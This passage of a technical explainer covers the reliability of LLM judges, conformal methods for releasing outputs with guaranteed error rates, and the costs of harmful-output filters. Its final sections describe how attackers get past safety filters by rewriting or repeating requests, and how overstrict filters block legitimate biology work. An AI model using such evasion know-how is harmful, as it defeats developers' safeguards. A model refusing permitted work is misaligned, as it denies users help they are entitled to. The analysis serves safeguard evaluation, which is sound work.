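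Ranking two models also gets harder as they get closer in quality. If Model A's true win rate is 51%, it comes out ahead on 1,000 pairs only 60% of the time. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, point out that developers often use judges to compare systems of similar capability, unlike in the usual tests of judges. A judge that correctly ranks a strong model above a weak one may not be able to tell which of two successive versions of a model is better.

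### Judges that favour one model

The calculation depends on the judge making mistakes equally often in both directions. Keep its overall accuracy at 70%, but let it be right on 61% of the pairs where Model A is better and 81% of the pairs where Model B is better. Model A's observed win rate is now

$$0.55\times 0.61+0.45\times 0.19\approx 0.42$$

so the worse model appears to be clearly better. Judging 10,000 pairs would only make the wrong ranking more certain. A much smaller bias is enough to reverse the order, since it flips once the first figure falls below about 68% and the second rises above about 72%.

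A judge biased towards the stronger model can rank two models correctly and still misjudge individual answers. If one model gives the better answer on 80% of prompts and the judge always picks that model, the judge is right on 80% of pairs and ranks the models correctly, but it is wrong on every pair where the weaker model did better.

Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) found both patterns in *JuStRank*. They had 48 judges score the answers of 63 systems to 500 prompts. The judges were ten language models, each used with four kinds of instruction, and eight reward models, which are trained to output a quality score. They used Kendall's τ to compare each judge's ranking of the systems with a ranking from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite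 orders. The best judge reached 0.83, which means it ordered about 92% of pairs as people had.

Some judges exaggerated the gaps between systems. Where people preferred one system about 80% of the time, the judge Llama-405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. Judges that exaggerated more also tended to rank systems better. The exaggeration could be a bias towards strong systems, although Gera and colleagues note that disagreements among the human voters could also have made the human win rates less extreme. Other biases did distort the rankings. Many judges put the model Athene-70B first, and GPT-4-0613 had a median rank of 38th, compared with 27th in the human ranking.

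The judges that did best on RewardBench, a test of single comparisons, weren't always the best at ranking systems. Similarly, in the 2025 evaluation task at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), large language models did well at scoring whole translation systems. But on single segments, usually a sentence or a paragraph, they did worse than baseline metrics that compare a translation with a human reference. Choosing a translation system might therefore require a different tool from checking one contract clause.

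### Five judges and 4,000 human votes

A more recent test is less favourable to judges as rankers. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges grade 4,000 pairs of answers from nine systems in Chatbot Arena. A person had already voted on each pair. Each judge graded every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time, and Han and Kim recorded a tie if the judge's preference changed.

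Agreement on single pairs was low for every judge. The median Cohen's κ was 0.22, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges' rankings of the systems varied widely. Nine systems form 36 pairs, and the table shows how many of these each judge ordered as the voters did.

| Judge | κ with single votes | System pairs in the human order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 34 of 36 |
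| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 30 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 30 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 21 of 36 |

Haiku and Flash-Lite behave much like the judge with 70% accuracy. Their verdicts on single pairs of answers matched the human votes poorly, but 25 verdicts were enough to reproduce the human preference on 22 of the 23 pairs of systems with a clear gap. Reproducing it with human votes took samples of 50 or more on eight of those pairs.

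The other three judges, Sonnet, Opus and Luna, failed to settle on the human preference for 6, 8 and 16 of the 23 pairs respectively, even with as many as 100 verdicts on each pair. Compared with the human votes, Opus favoured systems from its own provider, Anthropic, by 17 points more than it favoured other providers' systems. The voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine systems, but both Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 ranked it fourth.

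The low κ values reflect disagreement with the voters, which doesn't always mean the judges were wrong. Each pair had only one user's vote, and that user may have voted carelessly or for a pleasant style. The researchers had also excluded tied votes, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement. They cite an analysis by the Arena team in which the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time when all twelve judges chose the same answer. That could mean the judges share a bias, that voters are inconsistent, or both. Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may explain some of its poor result.

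*RankJudge* (2026) avoids the problem of doubtful votes by generating pairs of conversations in which one is unambiguously worse. It also uses a strict scoring rule to separate correct judgments from lucky guesses, since a coin toss picks the right conversation half the time. The choice of judge matters a great deal even on these clear-cut pairs. Scores for 21 leading judges spanned nearly 1,200 points on the Elo scale used in chess, and the weaker judges were much worse at detecting some kinds of failure than others.

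### What a second judge adds

One safeguard is to ask the judge again or ask a different one. Asking the same judge again adds little if it repeats its mistakes. Flash-Lite gave the same verdict all three times on every pair Han and Kim used to test this, although its agreement with the voters was only modest.

Adding a second judge from another provider helped with Luna, but not when Haiku was paired with Flash-Lite. On its own, Luna reached a clear conclusion about 14 of the 23 system pairs and was right about seven of them. When Haiku had to agree with it, seven of the eight remaining conclusions were right, but the other 15 pairs had no conclusion. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree gained nothing because they were right on the same 22 pairs and wrong on the same one. A user without human votes can't tell which of these situations applies.

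*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that if a judge treats every model's answers alike, right-or-wrong grades are enough to recover the models' ranking, but grades with three or more levels may not be. Suppose answers deserve 0, 1 or 2 points, and a judge grades the 0s and 2s correctly but gives 0 to 90% of the answers that deserve 1, and 2 to the rest. A model whose answers all deserve 1 averages 0.2 from this judge. A model with 60% zeros and 40% twos averages 0.8, as it should, so the judge ranks it above the first model even though the first model deserves the higher average.

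Judges can also fail at ranking because the task is a matter of taste. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that, for marketing ideas, the rank correlation between judges and human panels was typically 0.35 or less, and that changing the judge often reordered the models. It advises against using judges to choose between models for such work.

Developers may also use the same judge to choose a system's answers and to grade the system afterwards. A system could write ten answers to each prompt and submit the one its judge scores highest, which would raise the system's grade even where the judge evaluates answers poorly. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results of one search method and then grading that method against them, which gives it a perfect score.

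The most dependable remedy is to collect some human labels for the task. Bavaresco (2025) recommends this before using a judge on any particular task, and Han and Kim suggest that a small labelled set would help more than extra verdicts from a badly chosen judge. Evaluators can also use the labels to adjust an estimated failure rate for the judge's mistakes, but not to identify which of its verdicts on new answers are wrong. A pharmacist therefore still has to read a leaflet that has passed a judge with 70% accuracy.

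## Releasing outputs with a guaranteed average error rate

A judge with 70% accuracy can't replace the pharmacist, but an organisation that produces many outputs may not need a person to read every one. The hospital with hundreds of AI-drafted radiology reports a day, for example, could release only the drafts that score above a cut-off and accept that a few of them will be bad.

Conformal methods set that cut-off using past outputs that people have labelled. *Conformal selection* releases or holds back whole outputs. *Conformal factuality* deletes doubtful claims from an answer and releases the rest. Both provably limit the average error rate, however poor the model or the scores are. If the scores are poor, the methods release very little.

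### Conformal selection

Conformal selection limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of bad outputs among those released. A batch with no released outputs counts as 0%. Jin and Candès published the method in 2023, and *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) adapted it to generative models. The method has five steps.

1. Experts label a collection of past outputs as good or bad.
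2. The operator splits the collection at random and uses one part to train a predictor of quality. The predictor can use any signal that is available without an expert, such as the agreement between repeated answers.
3. The predictor scores the remaining past outputs, called the calibration set, and the new outputs.
4. Each new output gets a *conformal p-value*. If the calibration set has $n$ outputs and the new output has a score of $\hat A$, this is

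$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{bad calibration outputs that score at least } \hat A\}}{n+1}$$

5. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule decides how many outputs to release. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{\alpha k}{m}$$

and releases the $k$ outputs with the smallest p-values. Here $\alpha$ is the target false discovery rate.

A small p-value means few bad outputs scored as high as the new one. Suppose the calibration set has 99 outputs, 25 of them bad, and five new outputs have p-values of 0.01, 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.21. No bad calibration output scored as high as either of the first two. Three bad ones scored at least as high as the third, eight at least as high as the fourth, and 20 at least as high as the fifth.

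The rule can be rearranged as $m\,p_{(k)}/k\le\alpha$, where the left side estimates the share of bad outputs among the $k$ released. Based on the third p-value, about 4% of all outputs are estimated to be bad and score at least as high as the third new one. Among five new outputs, we would then expect about 0.2 such bad ones, which is 6.7% of the total if three are released.

| Outputs released | Largest p-value among them | Estimated share that are bad |
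|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 6.7% |
| 4 | 0.09 | 11.3% |
| 5 | 0.21 | 21% |

The rule releases as many outputs as the target allows, which is three at a target of 10% and two at 5%. At 0.5% it releases none, because the p-value can't be lower than 1/100 with 99 calibration outputs. With 199 calibration outputs, the operator could release all five new outputs at that target if each scored higher than every bad calibration output. Releasing only one of the five would require at least 999.

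### What the guarantee promises

The theorem guarantees that if the operator ran the whole procedure many times, each time with a fresh calibration set and a fresh batch, the share of released outputs that are bad would average at most 10%. The 10% target can't describe the three outputs released in the example, because the share of bad ones among three must be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Nine batches with no bad outputs and one in which every released output was bad would average 10%, which meets the target.

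The guarantee is therefore population-level, even though the method judges each output. It doesn't certify the individual report a doctor is reading, and the impossibility theorems described earlier rule out a useful guarantee for individual reports without further assumptions. The population-level guarantee holds only if the new outputs are exchangeable with the calibration set.

Batch size also matters, because a batch with no released outputs counts as having a 0% error rate. Suppose a fifth of all outputs are bad and the predictor's scores are random. With a large calibration set and a large batch, the estimated share of bad outputs is about 20% at most cut-offs, so a method with a 10% target usually releases nothing. If the operator instead runs the method on one output at a time, the rule becomes $p\le 0.1$, which releases the higher-scoring half of the outputs. A fifth of the released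 outputs are bad, twice the share the target seems to allow. The guarantee still holds because the other half of the batches are empty and count as 0%, which brings the average over all batches to 10%.

An operator who wants the target error rate to describe the released outputs should collect new outputs into large batches. When a batch releases many outputs, the guaranteed average error rate and the error rate among the released outputs are nearly the same.

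### Trivia questions and chest X-rays

Gui and colleagues tested the method on OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat, two language models now several generations old. They used 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with reference answers. In each of 500 runs, the method had up to 2,000 labelled questions to learn from and 500 new answers to select from.

The average false discovery rate stayed within the target for both models. At a 5% target, the method released up to half of LLaMA-2's correct answers but almost none of OPT's. About half of OPT's answers were wrong before any selection, compared with at most a quarter of LLaMA-2's. If LLaMA-2 answers 375 of 500 questions correctly, the method would release about 188 correct answers and about ten wrong ones. It would hold back about 300 others, most of them correct.

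A simpler approach is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right and release the answers it rates at 95% or more. Gui and colleagues found that this approach exceeded the target error rate because the models were overconfident. It also released fewer of the right answers than conformal selection did, because the models' ratings were less accurate at separating right answers from wrong ones.

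Their second experiment used chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of scans with radiologists' reports. The researchers joined an image-recognition network to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and trained the combined model to write reports. It wrote ten reports for each scan. The first was the candidate for release, and the predictor scored it using the agreement among all ten.

The average error rate again stayed within the target, and 500 labelled scans were enough for the method to work well. The method released a smaller share of the good outputs than it had for the trivia questions. In one run, the cut-off score was 0.592. A report that wrongly described an enlarged heart scored 0.194, so the method held it back. Another report, which correctly described clear lungs and a normal heart outline, scored 0.875 and was released.

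The definition of a "good" report is a weak point in these experiments. A program called CheXbert extracted 14 yes-or-no findings from the generated report and from the radiologist's, and at least 12 had to match, so a report could miss a collapsed lung and still count as good. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that CheXbert's scores can differ from human evaluation and suggest repeating the experiment with human labels.

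Labels can also be too strict. In the trivia experiment, a program graded each answer by comparing its wording with a reference answer. It marked "Kit Kat Klub" wrong because the reference answer was "KitKat", and the method released that answer, so it counted as an error. The guarantee limits errors as the labels define them, so a hospital would need labels from radiologists.

### Deleting doubtful claims

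Holding back a whole answer is wasteful if only one of its ten claims is wrong. Mohri and Hashimoto introduced conformal factuality in 2024 to remove the doubtful claims and keep the rest. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as follows:

1. A language model splits each answer into short claims that make sense on their own.
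2. A scorer rates how likely each claim is to be true, often by comparing it with a reference text.
3. For each of $n$ labelled past answers, the method finds the score of the highest-scoring false claim. A cut-off at that score would remove every false claim from that answer.
4. The method sorts these $n$ scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the cut-off for new answers.
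5. It deletes every claim in a new answer that doesn't score above the cut-off, and a language model joins the remaining claims into a paragraph.

Suppose there are 19 labelled answers and the target is 90%. Since 20 × 0.9 = 18, the cut-off is the 18th-lowest of the 19 scores, which is the second-highest, say 0.85. If a new answer's claims score 0.97, 0.91, 0.82, 0.70 and 0.35, the method keeps the first two. It keeps a false claim only if the new answer's highest-scoring false claim would rank in the top two among all 20 answers. If the answers are exchangeable, the chance of that is 2 in 20, or 10%.

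The promise is

$$\Pr\{\text{every remaining claim is true}\}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

This guarantee is stricter than a limit on the share of false claims, since one false claim makes the whole answer a failure. Like the guarantee for selection, it holds on average over repeated use. In *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026) note of their own version that conformal guarantees hold "on average, not per-prediction".

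The guarantee also doesn't cover what the method deletes. If the method removes a true warning about drinking alcohol from a medicine leaflet, the removal doesn't count as an error. Even an output with all its text deleted counts as error-free.

### How much of an answer survives

When the target error rate is strict, very little of the output is left. Hittesdorf and colleagues worked with a model's solutions to 202 competition mathematics problems. The solutions averaged 7.3 claims each. They started from *coherent factuality*, a version of the method that keeps a step only if it also keeps the earlier steps that step depends on.

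Before filtering, 81% of the solutions contained no errors. With a target of 97%, coherent factuality kept an average of 0.73 claims per solution. It therefore deleted nine-tenths of the text to remove errors from about a sixth of the solutions. An average of 0.73 means that at least 27% of the solutions had no claims left, and more if any solution kept more than one.

The usual scorer checks how often a claim reappears when the model solves the problem again, which penalises correct but unusual methods. One 12-step solution was entirely correct but relied on Vieta's formulas, which the model rarely used in its other attempts. At a 94% target, coherent factuality deleted all 12 steps.

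Hittesdorf and colleagues trained a scorer that combines 30 features, including a claim's position and its links to other claims. It kept nine of those 12 steps. Across all the problems, it raised the average number of claims kept at the 97% target from 0.73 to 1.76, which is still only a quarter of the original text. Actual coverage was within half a percentage point of the target. At 98% and above, even the trained scorer rejected everything, because the calibration data contained too few solutions with errors to set a stable cut-off.

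Modest targets can also remove most of the correct claims. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) applied conformal factuality to long answers about subjects such as cities, books and films. With a target of 80%, the method deleted 82% of the correct claims written by the model Mistral 7B and 81% of those written by Gemma-3 12B.

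Chen and colleagues argue that the usual measure of success hides this problem because it counts an empty answer as correct. They add the *non-empty rate*, the share of answers that keep at least one claim, and *sufficient correctness*, the share that still contain enough correct information to answer the question. In their experiments on biographies, mathematics and search-engine questions, answers were often empty or uninformative when the target was high. The models had been given reference text sufficient to answer every question, so an empty answer was a system failure rather than a sensible refusal.

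A larger scorer didn't reliably help. On the biographies, a small model trained to check whether one text supports another kept at least as many true claims as far larger language models did. Chen and colleagues estimate that it needed about a thirtieth of the computation of gpt-oss-20b, one of the language models they used as scorers. On mathematics, the language models kept more true claims than the small model.

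### When new outputs differ from the calibration set

Neither method can detect from its scores alone that the calibration set is out of date. Suppose a hospital's calibration set has 1,000 reports, of which 200 are bad, and 360 good reports and 40 bad ones score above the cut-off. About 10% of the reports the hospital releases are then bad. Now suppose a new scanner doubles the number of bad reports per 1,000 to 400. If the predictor works as well as before, 270 good reports and 80 bad ones pass the same cut-off, so 23% of released reports are bad. But the Benjamini–Hochberg estimate still uses the old count of bad reports, so it rises only to about 12%, and the method tightens the cut-off much less than it should.

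Chen and colleagues tested conformal factuality under such changes. In one experiment they filtered answers from three small open-weight models, calibrating first with 50 examples from the model under test and then with 50 examples written by GPT-4 and labelled by people. With the GPT-4 examples, the share of error-free answers often fell below the target, especially when the target was high. For Qwen3-4B, the drop was largest on mathematics. Some scorers still met the target with that model, but only by deleting many more true claims, and they missed it with other models.

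In another experiment, the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in new answers with *distractors*, which are plausible false claims written by a language model. They left the calibration set unchanged. The share of error-free answers dropped sharply as the number of distractors rose, and on mathematics it was well below the target even at 10%.

An operator who expects distractors can add some to the calibration set. When 25% distractors were present in new answers, adding 25% to the calibration set restored the guarantee, but far more answers were empty. Adding only 10% left the share of error-free answers well below the target. The operator therefore has to know roughly how common these false claims will be, and even then the scorer can't separate many of them from true ones.

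These tests were deliberately severe, since real answers rarely have a quarter of their true claims swapped for convincing false ones. But switching to a new model is routine, and the GPT-4 experiment shows that this alone can break the guarantee.

### Evening out the errors

Even when a calibration set matches new outputs perfectly, a single cut-off may be too lenient for some subjects and too strict for others. Rubashevskii and colleagues measured this on eight categories, with 300 answers in each. At an 80% target, the share of Mistral 7B's answers without errors was 86% for inventions and 73% for landmarks. For Gemma-3 12B, it ranged from 88% for films to 65% for artworks.

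The adaptive version trains a small neural network to predict, from the prompt, how strict the cut-off needs to be. The method then divides each claim's uncertainty score by this prediction and applies one conformal cut-off to the results. The overall guarantee holds even if the network predicts badly, because the method uses a separate part of the data to set the final cut-off. How evenly the errors are spread depends on the network.

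| Method, with an 80% target | Mistral 7B, lowest to highest category | Average gap from target | Gemma-3 12B, lowest to highest category | Average gap from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 73.3–85.6% | 3.6 points | 65.1–87.7% | 6.5 points |
| Adaptive | 79.0–81.5% | 0.9 points | 77.7–81.4% | 0.9 points |
| A cut-off for each category | 79.7–80.8% | 0.3 points | 79.3–81.0% | 0.5 points |

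The adaptive method removed most of the unevenness without deleting more correct claims overall. It deleted more where the single cut-off had been too lenient and fewer where it had been too strict. But its results varied more across random splits of the data. A separate cut-off for each category worked best, so an operator who knows the relevant categories in advance and has enough labels in each can use that simpler method.

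Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, adjust the cut-off to the difficulty of the prompt. Their guarantee is different, in that the method returns a set of sampled answers that should include at least one correct answer. On school mathematics problems with a 95% target, sets built with a single cut-off included a correct answer 79.9% of the time in the worst of five difficulty groups, compared with 88.5% for the adjusted cut-off. The adjustment also reduced the average set size from 4.7 answers to 2.4.

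That is a real improvement over a single cut-off, but the worst group still fell short of 95%. Two simpler methods did nearly as well. An adjusted cut-off without the conformal correction also reached 88.5% in the worst group. Returning only the top-ranked answer succeeded on 96.4% of all problems and 86.5% of those in the worst group, and the user did not have to choose between several answers. The correction made more difference on simulated data, where the target was 90%. There the worst group reached 57.4% with a single cut-off, 84.3% with an adjusted one, and 88.7% when Ye and colleagues added the correction.

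Adjusted cut-offs may also help publishers choose synthetic training data. In *Filtering with Confidence*, Wu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell arctic foxes from toucans using about 170 real photographs. They then added altered copies, half of them deliberately poor. Average accuracy was 78.6% without the copies and 80.2% with all of them. Filtering the copies with one conformal cut-off lowered accuracy to 76.3%, while adjusting the cut-off to each image raised it to 82.3%. The ranking is tentative because each average comes from only five runs, and results varied by several points between runs.

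### A checklist for operators

An operator planning to use either method should settle four matters first.

1. *Who labels the past outputs?* The labellers should judge the property that matters to users, and the operator should measure how often they agree. When Chen and colleagues had two graduate students label 200 claims as true or false, the students agreed on only 73%. GPT-5 nano, the model that labelled the rest of the data, agreed with each student about 77% of the time. That makes it a reasonable substitute for one student, but a 95% guarantee based on such labels is much less precise than it sounds.

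2. *How fresh is the calibration set?* It should be a random sample of recent outputs from the same model, with the same scorer and the same mix of requests as in current use. It should include outputs that the method would have held back, because a sample of released outputs alone would contain too few bad ones. A conformal factuality target of 99% needs at least 99 labelled answers to give any usable cut-off, and far more to give a stable one.

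3. *What happens to held-back outputs?* Gui and colleagues suggest sending them to human experts. The operator should budget for this, since in the trivia example people would have had to check about 300 of 500 answers. Automatically generating new answers until one passes isn't a safe substitute. The answers that finally pass would be the survivors of several attempts, so the guarantee wouldn't cover them unless the calibration outputs had gone through the same process. An answer that has lost all its claims, or the ones the user needed, should go to a person too.

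4. *When will the operator recalibrate?* Any change to the model, its instructions, the scorer or the program that splits answers into claims calls for new labels, as does a new group of users. Some changes happen without anyone announcing them, so experts should also label a small random sample of all outputs every week or month. If 20 of 100 released outputs in that sample turn out to be bad when the target is 10%, the operator should stop automatic release until a new calibration set is ready.

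## Filtering harmful outputs when they are rare

In the hospital example, one in five draft reports was bad. Harmful replies from a public chat service, such as working instructions for a poison, are far rarer. At such a low base rate, even a good filter is wrong about most of the replies it flags.

Suppose a service sends one million replies, 100 of them harmful. Its filter has a sensitivity of 95% and a *false alarm rate* (the share of harmless replies it flags) of 0.5%.

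| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 5,000 | 5,095 |
| Let through | 5 | 994,900 | 994,905 |

Only 95 of the 5,095 flags are right, or 1.9%. With a base rate $b$, sensitivity $s$ and false alarm rate $f$, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{bs}{bs+(1-b)f}$$

For half of its flags to be right, this filter would need a false alarm rate of about 0.0095%, or one harmless reply in 10,500.

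Accuracy hides the problem. The filter is right about 99.5% of replies, but a filter that never flagged anything would be right about 99.99%.

A filter's blocks can be mostly right on a test set but mostly wrong in real traffic, because many test sets contain far more harm than real traffic does. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) tested a filter for AI agents on 2,000 conversation turns, about half of which it should have blocked. The basic version blocked 747 turns correctly and 37 wrongly, so 95% of its blocks were right. At the same error rates, if only 100 of a million turns were harmful, it would block 75 correctly and about 37,000 wrongly, so only 0.2% of its blocks would be right.

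### Choosing a threshold from the costs

A flag that is probably wrong can still be worth acting on. Let $c_m$ be the cost of letting a harmful reply through and $c_f$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. By the same reasoning as for the agent that deletes files, blocking is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above

$$\frac{c_f}{c_f+c_m}$$

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold for blocking a reply is a 0.1% chance that it is harmful, and a reply with a 1.9% chance is well above it.

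A filter's score often isn't a reliable probability, so an operator may do better to add up the losses at several cut-offs. The table does this for three settings of one filter, counting each wrongful block as a loss of one unit.

| Setting | Harmful let through | Harmless blocked | Total cost if a miss costs 100 | If it costs 1,000 | If it costs 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 20 | 500 | 2,500 | 20,500 | 2,000,500 |
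| Middle | 5 | 5,000 | 5,500 | 10,000 | 505,000 |
| Strict | 1 | 50,000 | 50,100 | 51,000 | 150,000 |

The loose setting is cheapest if a miss costs less than 300 wrongful blocks, and the strict one if it costs more than 11,250.

AUROC is the same for all three settings, so it can't settle the choice. It can also mislead someone choosing between filters. Suppose a filter scores 1% of harmless replies above every harmful one, and the other 99% below every harmful one. Its AUROC is 0.99, but at a false alarm rate of 0.5% it catches no harmful replies.

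Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how they chose cut-offs at Google DeepMind for filters that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms for ordinary requests and 5 on missed attacks. These weights apply to rates, and ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks, so one false alarm changes its rate far less than one miss does. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a single miss counts about 1,000 times as much as a single false alarm, even though the false-alarm rate has ten times the weight.

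*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a filter whose scores almost all lie at the two extremes, so an operator cannot tune it to a strict false alarm rate.

### Adding a second check

Suppose the service runs a second check on the 5,095 flagged replies, with a sensitivity of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. If the two checks err independently, the second also flags about 90 of the 95 harmful replies and 50 of the 5,000 harmless ones. About 64% of the remaining flags are correct, but ten harmful replies now get through instead of five.

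The checks' errors usually aren't independent. The 5,000 harmless replies are the ones that the first check misclassified as harmful, such as an explanation for a pharmacology student of how nerve agents affect the body. A second check that uses the same text and was trained on similar examples will often make the same mistake. If it flags 20% of these replies instead of 1%, 1,000 false alarms remain, and only 8% of the remaining flags are correct.

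It matters less here if both checks would miss the same harmful replies, because a reply that the first check misses never reaches the second.

A second check helps more if it uses different evidence from the first. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared three filters at Anthropic on hostile test conversations. Two were separate language models, and the third was a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the protected model computes internally as it writes. The two language models' scores correlated more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with the larger language model's. Pairing the probe with the larger language model also stopped more attacks than pairing the two language models.

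Probes also need very little computation. In one example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about a twenty-thousandth as much as a small language model. Their final system therefore runs a probe on all traffic and a language model only on what the probe flags. Of every million queries, about 55,000 went to the language model and 500 ended in a refusal. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because each one takes only some computing time.

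Kramár and colleagues used their probe to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini gave a lower error rate than using the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars were wide. Sending many more made the results worse.

### Published error rates

Developers have published several kinds of error rate for their filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's filter, which checked prompts and replies separately. The 2026 version checks each reply together with its prompt. OpenAI added a monitor for biological and chemical threats to its o3 and o4-mini models in 2025, according to AI Lazy News' *OpenAI’s latest AI models have a new safeguard to prevent biorisks*.

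Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, sends flagged requests to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a *fallback*. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's launch figure for fallbacks, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that it later fell.

| Filter | Reported rate | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points | 5,000 sampled Claude.ai conversations |
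| Anthropic, 2025 | Over 95% of hostile attempts refused | Automated tests |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 0.05% of queries refused | Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | One high-risk weakness found in about 198,000 attempts | Testers trying to defeat the filter |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | 98.7% of risky prompts blocked | OpenAI's tests |
| Fable 5 at launch | No fallback in over 95% of sessions | Early user sessions |
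| Fable 5, August 2026 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Anthropic's tests across its products |

These rates use different units. If a session has 20 requests and a filter flags 0.25% of requests at random, about 5% of sessions contain a flag. The count of weaknesses is the number of attack methods that succeeded, so it doesn't measure the miss rate, which is the share of harmful requests that got through.

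Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as the share of all queries refused, so it isn't strictly a false alarm rate. *Exstill* (2026), which reviews how the large developers screen traffic, instead describes it as the share of harmless queries refused. If 100 in every million queries were harmful and the filter caught them all, a fifth of its 500 refusals per million would be correct.

The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% also overstates the improvement. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design, it refused 0.073% of production queries. Two intermediate designs refused 0.038% and 0.036%, slightly less than the final one. The reduction in computing overhead is clearer. The 2025 filters added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, while Anthropic says the new system adds about 1%.

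False alarm rates can change even between two ordinary populations. Cunningham and colleagues set the older design and the first intermediate one to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's traffic, the same two filters refused 0.073% and 0.038%, respectively.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model's filters reached the maximum score on a test of harmful cybersecurity exchanges. To measure wrongful blocks, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, but more than Claude Opus 5 did. These rates depend partly on the language model's judgment of what counts as defensive.

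### People who are trying to get past the filter

Harmful conversations are too rare in ordinary traffic to measure how well a filter detects them. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 5,000 would contain an average of 0.5 harmful conversations. Developers therefore measure false alarms on ordinary traffic and detection on harmful examples they have collected or written.

A fixed set of harmful examples poorly represents requests from people determined to get harmful help, because these people may change a request after each refusal. Their requests then depend on the filter, so the requests and the fixed examples are no longer exchangeable, and the guarantee behind a conformal threshold no longer holds.

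Kramár and colleagues' results show how much the population matters. These are the error rates of one probe at one cut-off:

| Requests | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | 0.7% flagged |
| Harmless questions about security | 6.7% flagged |
| Plain requests for help with an attack | 8.6% missed |
| Attack requests rewritten to hide their purpose | 42% missed |

The research informed the filters that Google deployed in Gemini, but these aren't the deployed filters' error rates.

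If a filter blocks 98.7% of harmful prompts and attempts are independent, someone who tries 50 times has a 48% chance of getting at least one through. OpenAI acknowledged that blocked users may try again and said people would still need to monitor for misuse.

In its July 2026 safety document for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it worries less about a single biology reply that gets past one layer of defence because it expects an attacker to need tailored help over many steps, which frequent refusals or bans would hinder. This argument is reasonable for harms that require a long project, but it is much weaker when one reply is enough to do damage.

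### How strict should a filter be?

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says the company made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. At first, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions. It argues that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In September 2026, the company said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

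The filters hinder legitimate users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests triggered them and that some sessions stopped mid-task. Even after the August update, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. If these restrictions delay a treatment, that is also a harm, although nobody can trace it to a particular reply.

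Critics can also argue that a miss should count as harmful only insofar as it gives the user help they couldn't have got elsewhere. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's filters and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same ones. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in routine coding. Judged by that technique alone, the added false alarms seem to outweigh the benefit. Anthropic argues more broadly that, with a wide safety margin, people who get slightly past the filter get only low-risk help.

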